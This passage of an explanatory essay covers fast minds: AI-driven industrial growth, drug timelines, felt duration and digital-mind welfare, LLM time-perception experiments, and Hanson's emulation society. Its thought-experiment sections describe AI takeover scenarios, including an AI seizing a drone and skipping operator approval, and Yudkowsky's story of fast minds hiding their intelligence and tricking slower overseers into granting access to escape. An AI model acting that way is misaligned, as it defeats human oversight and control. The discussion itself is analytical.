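|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

With a delay of a year, designs that make production ten times as fast speed up growth only about threefold, so AI planners would gain a lot by shortening the delay. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months. The average delay would be about half that, because builders install much of the material near the end.

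Mining worse ore would reduce Binder's estimated growth rate only slightly. Changes in production methods could raise it, and *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. But one reader argued that advanced chip factories might be the bottleneck, since they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital needed, so the economy could build more chip factories to make up for the delay. He hadn't studied the industry in detail, and conceded that his tables might not show such a problem because they group chipmaking into a larger sector.

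These doubling times describe an economy already designed for growth. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts with existing factories. In 2025 companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots, and production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, so that growth rate is weak evidence of demand for useful robots. Production of industrial robot arms, an older product, was doubling only every eight years.

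Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Building a new factory would take six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take less than a year. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes for the joints, and current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

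Ten million robots working nonstop would do as much work as 42 million people working forty-hour weeks. That is a large workforce, but small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. The estimate assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots, so it describes the first few years better than later ones.

Binder also addresses the weak links. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects machines to learn the last tasks by then. As with accountants and wiring, this works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task.

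### A new drug

A single product shows more clearly which delays faster thinking can remove. The durations below are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of real drugs:

| Stage | Years at present | If thinking takes no time | With better planning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Trials in people | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |
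| Official review | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** | **5.5** |

Instant thinking removes the design stage and the time people spend choosing experiments, writing plans and analysing results, so the drug arrives 1.5 times as fast. Better planning can then shorten the physical work, for instance by letting researchers skip uninformative experiments, make several candidate molecules at once, and find suitable patients faster. In this example, that raises the speed-up to 2.2 times.

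Biology causes much of the remaining delay. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years, researchers have to follow patients for two years. An early change in the blood could sometimes shorten the wait, but researchers first have to show that it predicts heart attacks, which also takes long trials. Other delays come from legally required tests and review periods. Governments can change these requirements, at the risk of approving more drugs that harm people.

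Faster thinking could increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the wait for each one. If one candidate in ten passes its trials and better design raises that to one in five, the same trials yield twice as many drugs, but none arrives sooner. Output in the growth models is measured per year, so the doubling would appear only after the first better-designed candidates had finished their trials.

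### The speed of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, however fast its abilities improve. Companies have to turn an ability into a product, workers have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their procedures. Where mistakes can kill people, buyers and regulators also want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect. People often cite electric motors as a precedent, because many factories gained little from them until owners rearranged the work around them decades later.

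Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not stop it. He expects companies to take on capable AI systems much as they hire skilled workers, with less reorganisation than a new kind of machine requires. He adds that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, while the growth models depend on AI taking over whole jobs.

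Competition is a better reason to expect faster change. A new company can design its procedures around AI from the start and take customers from one that hasn't adapted. Within the software company that doubled its pull requests, AI clearly raised output only in the newer projects. But hospitals, courts and power grids face less competition, and a newcomer still has to follow their rules.

Countries also compete. Binder expects that if one government banned automated factories, another would allow them and grow rich. Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and the bans were gone by the 1840s. This is evidence that a ban can fail to keep a technology in one country. It is weaker evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's point, which is about how soon the people who obtain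 a technology can use it well.

### Months for software, decades for buildings

The same speedup can affect two industries very differently. Suppose thinking becomes 100 times faster, and it takes up 90% of a one-year software project but only 10% of a five-year construction project. By Amdahl's law, the software then takes less than six weeks, while the building still takes four and a half years.

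The difference grows when each project builds on the one before. In ten years the programmers could finish about 90 projects in a row and learn from every one, while the builders would finish two. Builders can test designs in simulations between projects, but they learn about leaks and cracks only from real buildings, and some of these problems appear years after the work ends.

Existing buildings further slow the spread of new designs. A company can send a new version of a program to all its users in a day, but people don't demolish a sound building just because a better design exists. If builders replace 2% of a country's buildings each year, a perfect design that appeared tomorrow would take 25 years to reach half of them. Robots could raise that rate by making construction cheaper, and then the pace would depend on how fast factories could make the robots and how often owners chose to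 rebuild and planning authorities approved it.

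## Whether a faster mind lives through more time

In models of research and growth, a fast mind matters for the work it does, whether or not it feels anything. If it does have feelings, another question is how much experience it has in an hour of clock time. The answer affects how bad an hour of pain would be for it, or how good an hour of pleasure would be.

People can misjudge how long an experience lasted without having felt it differently. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was no more than five. The mistake doesn't make the pain any less bad. Mogensen calls such a belief judged duration and distinguishes it from felt duration. The two can also differ in experiments. When people heard tones of up to half a minute, their reports of how fast time was passing had no relation to their estimates of how long a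 tone lasted.

Comparing felt duration between different minds is harder, because a mind that always ran fast would find its own pace normal. Mogensen tries to find out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and then asks whether some minds always have more of it.

### Three ways to measure an experience

The simplest measure is clock time. Some economists and psychologists ask people to rate how good or bad they feel from moment to moment, then add up the ratings over clock time. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that most people would reject this measure on reflection. He imagines a choice between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. In one, your brain runs twice as fast, so the hour is like two ordinary hours of pain. The common-sense choice is the other session, which suggests that we care about felt duration.

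A third possibility is to measure experience by the amount of content or processing. On this view, a mind that has twice as many thoughts and perceptions in an hour has twice as much experience, whether or not the hour feels longer.

A formula shows how much depends on the choice. If *i*(*t*) is the intensity of a pleasure or pain at clock time *t*, with pains negative, and *r*(*t*) is the rate of felt time, then welfare over a period is

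∫ *i*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) d*t*

Someone who measures experience by felt duration counts one clock hour of pain at a rate (*r*) of 100 as 100 hours, while for someone who measures it by the clock, *r* is always 1.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time, rather than calendar time, is the right measure of how much well-being a digital mind gains from living longer. They expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running it faster would then give it more life, at a cost that rises roughly in proportion to speed until the hardware approaches its limits.

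The choice between felt time and clock time also affects how speeding up a mind compares with running more copies of it. If a hundred copies at ordinary speed are each in pain for an hour, they have 100 hours of pain between them on either measure. One copy at 100 times the speed does the same amount of thinking in that hour, but it has 100 hours of pain if felt time counts and only one if clock time does.

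Felt time could also change how we weigh ordinary pleasures and pains, because time tends to pass slowly in pain and quickly when people feel good. If *r* were 1.2 in pain and 0.8 in pleasure, to use made-up values, an hour of pain would count 1.5 times as much as an hour of equally intense pleasure. Mogensen notes that this could explain why some philosophers think pain is worse than pleasure is good.

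The three measures give different results for a brain emulation and for a person in an accident:

| Case | Clock time | Felt duration | Amount of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulation runs at double speed for an hour | 1 hour | 2 hours, if feeling speeds up with processing | 2 hours |
| An operator pauses an emulation for a year between two moments | The year adds nothing if the emulation feels nothing during it | The year adds nothing | The year adds nothing |
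| A one-second fall seems to last ten seconds | 1 second | Up to 10 seconds, if the slowing was part of the experience | More than usual, if thoughts sped up |

The long pause is easy for all three views, but very short pauses are a problem for the clock view. Suppose an emulation is in pain, and the computer runs it at half speed by stopping for a microsecond after every microsecond of work. If the pauses don't count, slowing the emulation down adds nothing to its pain. If they do count, a defender of the clock view has to explain why a microsecond of inactivity counts and a year doesn't. One possible answer is that an experience continues through a short gap, as a screen holds its picture until the next refresh, but nobody knows how long that gap could be.

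### Whether time slows down in a fall

Survivors of accidents often report that time slowed down. *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips, 2013) cites interviews with people who had believed they were about to die. Of those interviewed, 78% reported a change in the passage of time, almost always a slowing, and 68% said that their thoughts had sped up. One driver said that the few seconds before his car stopped had seemed like five minutes. If those few seconds were three, his report taken literally would mean that time had slowed by a factor of 100.

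Phillips explains why such reports are puzzling. A climber falls for one second and says it seemed like ten. If an experience lasts as long as the event seems to last, her experience of the fall must continue for nine seconds after she hits the ground. That is hard to believe, especially if the impact knocks her unconscious.

His solution is that we perceive durations only in relation to one another, and that we compare events with our own thinking, among other things. In danger, the climber has many more thoughts than usual in one second, so the fall seems long compared with her thinking, although her experience still lasts only one second.

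An experiment from 1961 found a much smaller effect than the survivors' stories suggest. The researchers moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to say when five seconds had passed. Those moving towards it said so after 3.37 seconds, 20% sooner than those moving away, who said so after 4.22. But the experiment measured how people judged duration, and the result doesn't show whether time felt any different to them.

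In 2007, Stetson and colleagues tested whether fear makes people perceive time in finer detail. Volunteers dropped from a raised platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast to read normally. If time had slowed down as in a slow-motion film, they should have been able to read it, but they did no better than usual. They still judged their own fall to have lasted much longer than someone else's. The researchers concluded that the slowing happens in memory.

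Phillips objects that the experimenters assumed slower time must mean sharper vision. If the climber's thoughts sped up while her eyes worked as usual, she would still fail the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that people see events in slow motion, but not against the idea that they think faster.

The reports of faster thinking are also memories, so they could be wrong. The best evidence for them is indirect. Mogensen points out that people in these emergencies sometimes complete complicated sequences of actions in time to save their lives, which would be difficult at an ordinary speed of thought.

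Even if the climber's thoughts speed up, Mogensen doubts that this matters for her welfare. If she is in pain as she falls, he thinks the pain is no worse merely because her other thoughts run faster relative to it. Faster thinking might make her pay more attention to the pain or fear what comes next, but those changes would make the pain more intense, not longer.

On Phillips's theory, time would seem slow to an emulation that ran at double speed and watched the physical world, because events would happen at half their usual pace relative to its thoughts. If its operator moved it into a virtual room that also ran at double speed, events would return to their usual pace relative to its thoughts, and time would no longer seem slow. If felt duration in this sense determined how much pain the emulation suffered, the move would halve its pain without changing anything else about it.

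### Experience in frames

Another theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like those of a film, and that a period feels longer when it contains more of them. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a version in which each frame feels like one unit of time.

Some experiments suggest that perception works in frames. Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of lines in which some were shifted slightly to one side. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds. With shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain collects information for about 450 milliseconds and then starts again, but not everyone accepts the evidence for frames.

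If the theory is right, a faster emulation would probably have more frames per second. Mogensen asks why that should make its pain worse. One answer is that each frame of pain is a unit, so more frames mean more pain. But a mind without frames also seems possible, and its units would be hard to count. If an unbroken experience counted as a single unit, eight hours of pain would be no worse for this mind than one second of pain.

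Perhaps a mind with more frames notices brief peaks of pain that a slower mind averages out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and the intensity alternates between 9 and 1. The average badness is (81 + 1)/2 = 41 for a fast mind that feels each level, but 25 for a slow mind that feels a steady 5. Mogensen calls this idea a conjecture, and it gives no reason to think that a steady pain is worse for the fast mind.

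A third answer assumes that people are briefly unconscious between frames without noticing it. If each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, a higher frame rate could shorten the gaps and fill more of the hour with pain. But even with no gaps at all, the amount of pain could grow only by a factor of

1 + *y*/*x*

If each conscious moment lasted 40 milliseconds and each gap between moments lasted 60, filling the gaps could increase conscious time by a factor of at most 2.5. A millionfold increase would be possible only if we were conscious for about a millionth of our waking lives. Mogensen adds that this view still relies on clock time, because it implies that a pain is worse only if it fills more clock time.

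### What flickering lights show about animals

Some animals perceive and react much faster than people. A hunting assassin fly can process an image and prepare a response in six to nine milliseconds, while the light-sensitive cells in a human eye need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain. The whole hunt takes about a quarter of a second, so people can hardly follow it without slow-motion film.

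Researchers often compare species by their critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Haarlem, O’Connell and colleagues, in *The speed of sight*, describe it as a common measure of how finely a visual system separates signals in time. Mogensen gives these figures:

| Animal | Flashes per second | Multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 60 | 1 |
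| Pied flycatcher, a small songbird | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 | 3.3–5.8 |

A 2013 comparison of vertebrates by Kevin Healy and colleagues linked faster flicker fusion to small bodies and high metabolic rates.

If felt time rose in proportion to flicker fusion, an hour of pain for a bee with a threshold of 240 flashes a second would count as four human hours. The philosopher Jason Schukraft examined this idea for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that wanted to compare welfare across species. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* puts the chance that species differ in felt time in morally relevant ways at about 70%, based on human reports of altered time and on differences between animals in behaviour, nervous systems and perception. If species do differ in this way, Rethink Priorities expects songbirds and honeybees to suffer more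 per hour than comparable animals with slower experience, all else being equal.

Schukraft has less confidence in flicker fusion as a way to measure those differences. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, he puts the chance that it roughly tracks felt time at about 40%, even under ideal conditions. An animal that sees more changes per second may also experience more moments per second, but the few relevant experiments suggest that flicker fusion doesn't follow differences in how long people judge things to last. Fast vision could also evolve without changing felt time, for example because a bird needs it to catch insects in flight. Haarlem and colleagues similarly connect differences between species to their ways of life.

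The flicker fusion threshold doesn't seem to measure frames per second either. If human frames last 450 milliseconds, a light at the threshold flashes 27 times during each one. Other researchers link frames to a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second, but even that is at least five times slower than the threshold.

In *Research Summary*, Schukraft found only a handful of studies that tried to directly measure differences in felt time in people, and none in other animals.

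### Whether more content means more time

The flicker evidence is one way to connect felt time with how much a mind takes in. Lamprou Kokolaki (2024) found another by asking 164 people to classify short videos of everyday scenes as long or short. Videos with many events seemed longer. If content determines felt duration, a double-speed emulation would experience twice as much time because it would get through twice as many events.

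Lee thinks this confuses a clue to duration with duration itself. The brain may use the number of events to estimate how much time has passed, as people use the sand in an hourglass, but that doesn't make the number the same thing as felt time. A mind could take in a great deal of information without any mechanism for tracking time, or it could track time with an internal clock unaffected by that information.

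He also gives everyday counterexamples. Hearing separates events in time much more finely than sight, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly when we listen. Closing your eyes cuts off a huge amount of information without making time seem to speed up. These examples count against using total perceptual information as the measure, but less strongly against using the processing behind a particular feeling, such as a pain.

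Lee's own view is that experiences don't have a felt length of their own. A long experience is a series of short ones, each of which can present events as taking more or less time, but these don't add up to a total felt duration. Someone looking back can still have the impression that a pain lasted a long time.

Lee illustrates this with two people he calls Quickly and Slowly. Five minutes seem longer to Slowly than to Quickly. If both are in equally strong pain for five minutes, each moment of Slowly's pain matches a moment of Quickly's. Slowly may have more thoughts in that time and remember a longer ordeal, but Lee finds no difference in the pain itself.

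The same reasoning commits Lee to the view, which he admits is hard to accept, that a steady five-minute pain feels no different from within than a steady 15-minute pain, because each moment of the shorter one matches a moment of the longer one. But it also seems wrong to measure pain by later impressions. You would have good reason to dread a long operation without anaesthetic even if you would remember it as a short one. Lee accepts that we may have no good way to measure amounts of pleasure and pain, which would be a serious problem for most theories of what makes a life go well. His conclusion depends on treating experience as a series of separate wholes, a view he mainly defends elsewhere.

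People who want to count processing could answer that more of it can matter without feeling longer. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an online essay, criticises Schukraft for arguing that we should measure time subjectively because we measure happiness and suffering that way. According to the essay, Schukraft ignores the possibility that time matters because it measures how much of an experience there is. Twice as much processing might then mean twice as much pain, even if nobody could feel the difference.

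### One life at several speeds

Many people find the case for felt time most convincing when they imagine the same life at different speeds. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later use the recording to simulate her whole life on a computer, once over several decades and once in less than an hour. Both simulations perform the same calculations, so if those calculations produce consciousness, each simulated Simone has the same thoughts, pains and memories. It seems natural to conclude that the two lives are equally good for each Simone, and therefore that clock time doesn't matter.

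One argument for this conclusion is that no Simone could tell which version she was in. Mogensen replies that the argument requires matching the moments of one life with those of another. If we match them by clock time, the lives differ, since at the half-hour mark one Simone is middle-aged and the other is a newborn. If we match them by Simone's own sense of time, we have already assumed that felt time is what counts.

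Even if the moments of two lives can be matched so that the lives look the same, one may still be worse than the other. Mogensen imagines a mind that has almost no memory and feels one constant pain, which lasts one second in one case and two seconds in another. Matching each time *t* in the first case with 2*t* in the second makes the experiences indistinguishable at every moment, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

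This example is a good reply to the argument based on what Simone can tell, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain also involves twice as much processing. Someone who measures experience by processing could agree that the longer pain is worse and still say that Simone's lives are equal.

Another argument is that the computation is the same at every speed, and an abstract description of it gives the order of its steps but not their durations. Mogensen replies that this is a known gap in such descriptions. A real mind runs in time, so a full account of its experience may have to include how long the steps take.

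The clock view still has consequences that are hard to accept. On this view, the operator of a suffering emulation could halve its suffering by running the same calculations twice as fast, although the emulation would beg for help in the same words and remember the same ordeal. Running a happy emulation at half speed would double the value of its happiness without the emulation noticing any difference.

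### What applies to language models

Language models already show some of these differences. If OpenAI's Standard and Ultrafast tiers run GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, a given reply involves essentially the same calculations at either speed. A model also stops completely between messages. If a user returns to a conversation after a year, nothing in the text shows that more than a second has passed unless the software adds a date or the user mentions the delay.

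Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested whether models connect the length of a text with the time needed to write it. They gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. In some versions, the models also saw how many tokens each reply contained. In others, they saw misleading time records in which the longer reply had taken less time, so the shorter reply was the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models:

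| Model | Text only | With token counts | With misleading times | With misleading times and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

The smallest of the three models mostly chose the longer text, even when the times contradicted that choice. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, almost always chose according to the times. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can perceive the passage of time to some extent. But the models were judging replies that other systems had written, and a person could do the same with two printed transcripts without having felt any of the time it took to write them.

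In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told models that the user was in a hurry, and the models gave shorter answers that were no less accurate. This is useful, but a model can learn from written examples that people in a hurry want short answers.

Models do much worse at estimating their own running time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks and asked each model beforehand how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were typically too low and had no significant relation to the actual times.

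The models also misjudged how long tasks had taken when asked afterwards. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In longer tasks with software tools, GPT-4o sometimes reported working for 30 seconds when it had run for ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, using 11 pairs in which the task with the harder label was quicker. In one pair, a programming task labelled hard took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right, which suggests that it relied on how hard the tasks sounded. The evidence is thin, because even if all four models had been guessing, the chance of at least one doing that badly would have been about one in eight.

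The errors arise because models learn from text how long tasks take people, but their input doesn't include how fast their own hardware is running. They could use the number of tokens they have written as a rough clock, but only if they also had their speed in tokens per second. A developer could fix much of this by giving the model the current time at each step.

Such a fix wouldn't give the model a feeling of time. A kitchen timer measures ten minutes more accurately than a cook does, but nobody thinks it feels them. Conversely, someone in severe pain may feel time passing but have no idea how long the pain has lasted. These tests measure something like judged duration, so their scores aren't evidence for or against felt duration.

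The theories of felt time are also hard to apply to a model. On Phillips's account, people compare events around them with their own thoughts, but a model gets no new information from outside while it writes a reply. If each forward pass counted as a frame, a model would have more frames per second on Ultrafast than on Standard, but nobody has shown that a forward pass, which is a unit of calculation, corresponds to a moment of experience. If a model feels neither pleasure nor pain, *i* in the welfare formula is zero, and running it faster makes no difference to its welfare on any of the three views.

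## Thought experiments about fast and slow minds living together

Whether or not a fast mind feels its extra time, it would share a world with slower people and things. Nobody can observe such a world yet, so writers imagine one and work out what would happen. Anyone can check the arithmetic in their stories, but other parts depend on the writer's assumptions about what the minds would want and what rules they would live under.

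### The falling teacup

*On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom overestimates how long a falling teacup would seem to take to land. He says that when a friend drops the cup, the fall would last "several hours" for a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. A fall from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. From one metre, that is 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes for the fast mind. For the fall to last three hours for that mind, the friend would have to drop the cup from almost six metres.

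Meanwhile, the friend's body slowly takes on the look of "a frozen oops". If people need about 300 milliseconds to react, the friend's surprise would begin to show after 50 minutes of the fast mind's time, 25 minutes before the cup landed. In Bostrom's example, the mind uses the time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But if a website needed half a second to send a paper, the mind would wait 83 minutes for it and the cup would already have landed, so the papers would have to be on the mind's own computer beforehand. If the shop delivered the new cup the next day, the mind would wait 27 years for it.

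The fall would also be hard to see, because fast sensors collect little light, as Sandberg points out. To ordinary eyes running at 10,000 times human speed, a brightly lit room would look about as dark as a garden in moonlight.

### People who hardly seem to move

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses slow motion to explain why he considers AI dangerous. When he described a specific way AI could cause a disaster, people would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. He now shows a slow-motion video of a station platform where the people hardly move, and asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people. The systems would have 10 million years of their own time, and people would seem to them like plants or rocks.

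Critch says he has tried the comparison on about 30 people and shown the video to about half of them. Those who saw it seemed to him to spend much longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. His impression concerns how persuasive the comparison is, not how accurate it is.

The factor of 10 million comes from dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate, which overestimates how fast a machine thinks. One viewer calculated from the frame rates that the video runs only about 26 times slower than life. At 10 million times slower, a one-second step would last 116 days. Another reader thought a factor of 100 was plausible and that most of the argument would still hold at that speed.

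A more serious objection is that faster thinking doesn't make machines move faster. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a military drone would need at least 10,000 times the energy to fly 100 times as fast, and nobody builds drones to withstand such speeds. If an AI took over a drone that normally waits for a human operator's permission to fire, the AI could skip that wait but would still have to wait for the drone to move. If it needed people to carry out its plans, it would have to wait for them too.

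One reply was to imagine a war, or a contest between two companies, in which one side gets only four days for every year the other gets. The slower side would be at a great disadvantage even with identical equipment. Another reply was that a fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and consider every sentence from several angles before saying it. These are good reasons to expect an advantage in planning and persuasion, but they don't support the assumption that AI systems would also act 10 million times faster.

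### Humanity as the fast mind

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* makes humans the fast minds. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit a second, and after a month and a half the bits form a picture. The next picture starts ten years later. With so long to study each one, people work out much of the physics of another universe from the first three. They eventually conclude that their own universe is a simulation run by the slow and rather dim aliens who sent the pictures.

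People hide how clever they are and talk the aliens into giving them internet access. They then trick one of the aliens into mixing some chemicals, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people must think about 60 billion times faster. At that ratio, one picture every ten years for the people is about 190 pictures per second for the aliens, a plausible rate for a fast camera.

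The story takes the objection about drones into account, because the people have to use slow alien hands until they have fast machines of their own. But they also have advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140, they work together as a whole civilisation, and they keep to one plan for half a billion years.

Yudkowsky also assumes that enough thought can make up for very little data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is more cautious. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it gets less new information per hour of its own thinking but has longer to reflect on what it sees. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a limit, because a fixed amount of information may support only a limited number of conclusions.

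### Why emulations would run at different speeds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of a society whose minds run at many different speeds. Hanson assumes that brain emulations, which he calls ems, become cheap, and uses standard economics, physics and psychology to predict how they would live.

Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses* explains how the cost of an em depends on its speed. Because brains do a great many slow operations at the same time, and electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, he expects doubling an em's speed to about double its cost, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, he expects cost to rise faster than speed, with a limit of perhaps a billion times human speed at any price.

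At the slow end, memory matters more. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, halving an em's speed halves the computing it needs, but its mind takes up the same amount of memory. If *m* is the cost of memory and *c* the cost of computing at human speed, an em at *s* times human speed costs

*m* + *cs*

per hour of clock time. Once *cs* is much smaller than *m*, slowing the em down further saves almost nothing.

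Between these extremes, an hour of an em's own thinking costs the same at any speed. Language models are different, since operators pay more per token for higher speed. If speed costs an em nothing extra, it might seem that every em should run as fast as possible. Hanson lists seven considerations that would lead ems to choose different speeds:

- **Machines:** An em that controls a body or machine needs to react about as fast as the machine can respond.
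- **Conversation:** Ems that talk to each other often benefit from running at the same speed.
- **Delay:** The faster ems run, the closer together they must be to talk without noticeable gaps.
- **Races:** Fast ems are worth having on projects that compete with others or would otherwise take a long time.
- **Bargaining:** The faster thinker has an advantage in a negotiation or argument.
- **Coordination:** One fast em can do two connected tasks itself, while two slower ems would have to keep consulting each other.
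- **Rest:** An em that sleeps and relaxes at high speed is away from its job for less clock time.

The need to coordinate would produce very fast bosses. Hanson imagines a single em filling the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation. A boss running at 1,000 times the speed of its staff could spend an hour of its own time thinking about each of 1,000 people in every hour of theirs. A meeting that felt an hour long to the boss would last 3.6 seconds for the staff, so a slower em would have to move to faster hardware to take part.

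Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed. *Variations*, a chapter of his book, puts the uncertainty at a factor of four either way and says that the first ems would run at about human speed.

### Small bodies and crowded cities

Most ems would live in virtual reality, but some would have robot bodies. According to the introduction to *The Age of Em*, a natural body for an em running at 1,000 times human speed would be two millimetres tall, about a thousandth of a person's height.

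A full-size arm moving 1,000 times faster would need a million times the force and would break. An arm a thousandth as long has a billionth of the mass, and because it has less distance to cover, its acceleration rises only a thousandfold. It therefore needs a millionth of the force that a human arm needs. Its cross-section is also a millionth as large, so the stress on it is the same as on a person's arm.

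Gravity would feel weak to such an em. A teacup falling from a table one millimetre high would take 14 seconds of the em's time to land. The em could assemble small devices extremely quickly, but it couldn't lift a steel beam, so construction at human scale would still need large, slow machines.

Fast ems would have reason to live close together, because the signals between them would not speed up as their minds do. Hanson says that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. For ems at 1,000 times human speed, this means being within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which is a tenth of a second of the ems' own time. At human speed the limit is 15,000 kilometres, which reaches most of the Earth, but at a million times human speed it is only 15 metres.

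An em running at 1,000 times human speed could meet anyone in a large city without travelling. Angle's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) argues that em cities could grow much larger than ours because commuters wouldn't congest them. Faster ems would pay for space near the centre, although Hanson expects the very fastest to live mostly on the outskirts. As the cities spread, signals would take longer to cross them, so typical em speeds might slowly fall.

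### Status and growth

Hanson expects ems to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, because ems who work together would choose matching speeds. A one-minute speech would last eight minutes for a listener one level up. These levels would become social classes with their own cultures. Faster ems would more often be bosses, own more, live nearer the centre and hear news first, so others would look up to them. Slow ems would seem close to death. If the em era lasted two years of clock time, an em running at a millionth of human speed would live through about one minute of it.

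Voting would have to change too. Somebody could run up to a million very slow ems, each with a vote, for the price of running one at human speed, depending on the cost of memory. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed.

He expects the em economy to double about once a month. At 1,000 times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years to an em, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours, which doubles in 23 years. A hundred-year career would take only about five weeks of clock time, and a typical em wouldn't need to retrain much in that time.

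Hanson expects this rapid growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He doesn't think that faster thinking causes much of it. An em at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as 1,000 ems at human speed, so running ems faster gives an employer no more hours of work for the same money.

Given the speeds, the distances and body sizes follow from physics, but the social classes require ems to care about rank as people do. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book tacitly treats ems as just as human as anyone, and that only about 2% of it is about biological people. Fast minds unlike people would still have to be close together to talk quickly, but they might not care about status.

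### Waiting for an answer

Light travels through optical fibre at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum, so a message takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres and back. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that delay as a minute's wait for each answer from another fast mind. If it were talking to a person who took two seconds to reply, it would experience another 33 minutes of waiting. Moving its computer next door to the person would save only one of those 34 minutes.

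| Delay | Clock time | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal over 6,000 km of fibre and back | 60 milliseconds | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| A person's reply | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| A phone call | 10 minutes | 1 week | 19 years |
| A working day | 8 hours | 11 months | 900 years |

Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with each other. Organisations already leave out people who respond slowly, and engineers design programs to make as few requests as possible to slow components. He considers leaving slow people out unfair as well as inconvenient, because people need to be able to respond to one another to belong to a society. Where the fastest competitor takes everything, those who can't afford fast systems fall further behind, and speed can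 matter more than doing the job well or safely.

The engineer Keith Henson asks in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* how much delay a society can tolerate before it splits up. To a mind at a million times human speed, even light would seem to take 37 hours to go round the Earth. Henson thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. Sandberg says more precisely that an empire can't hold a province if rebels there can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. Rulers can get around this by letting local governors act on their own, and very fast minds on different continents might have to do the same.

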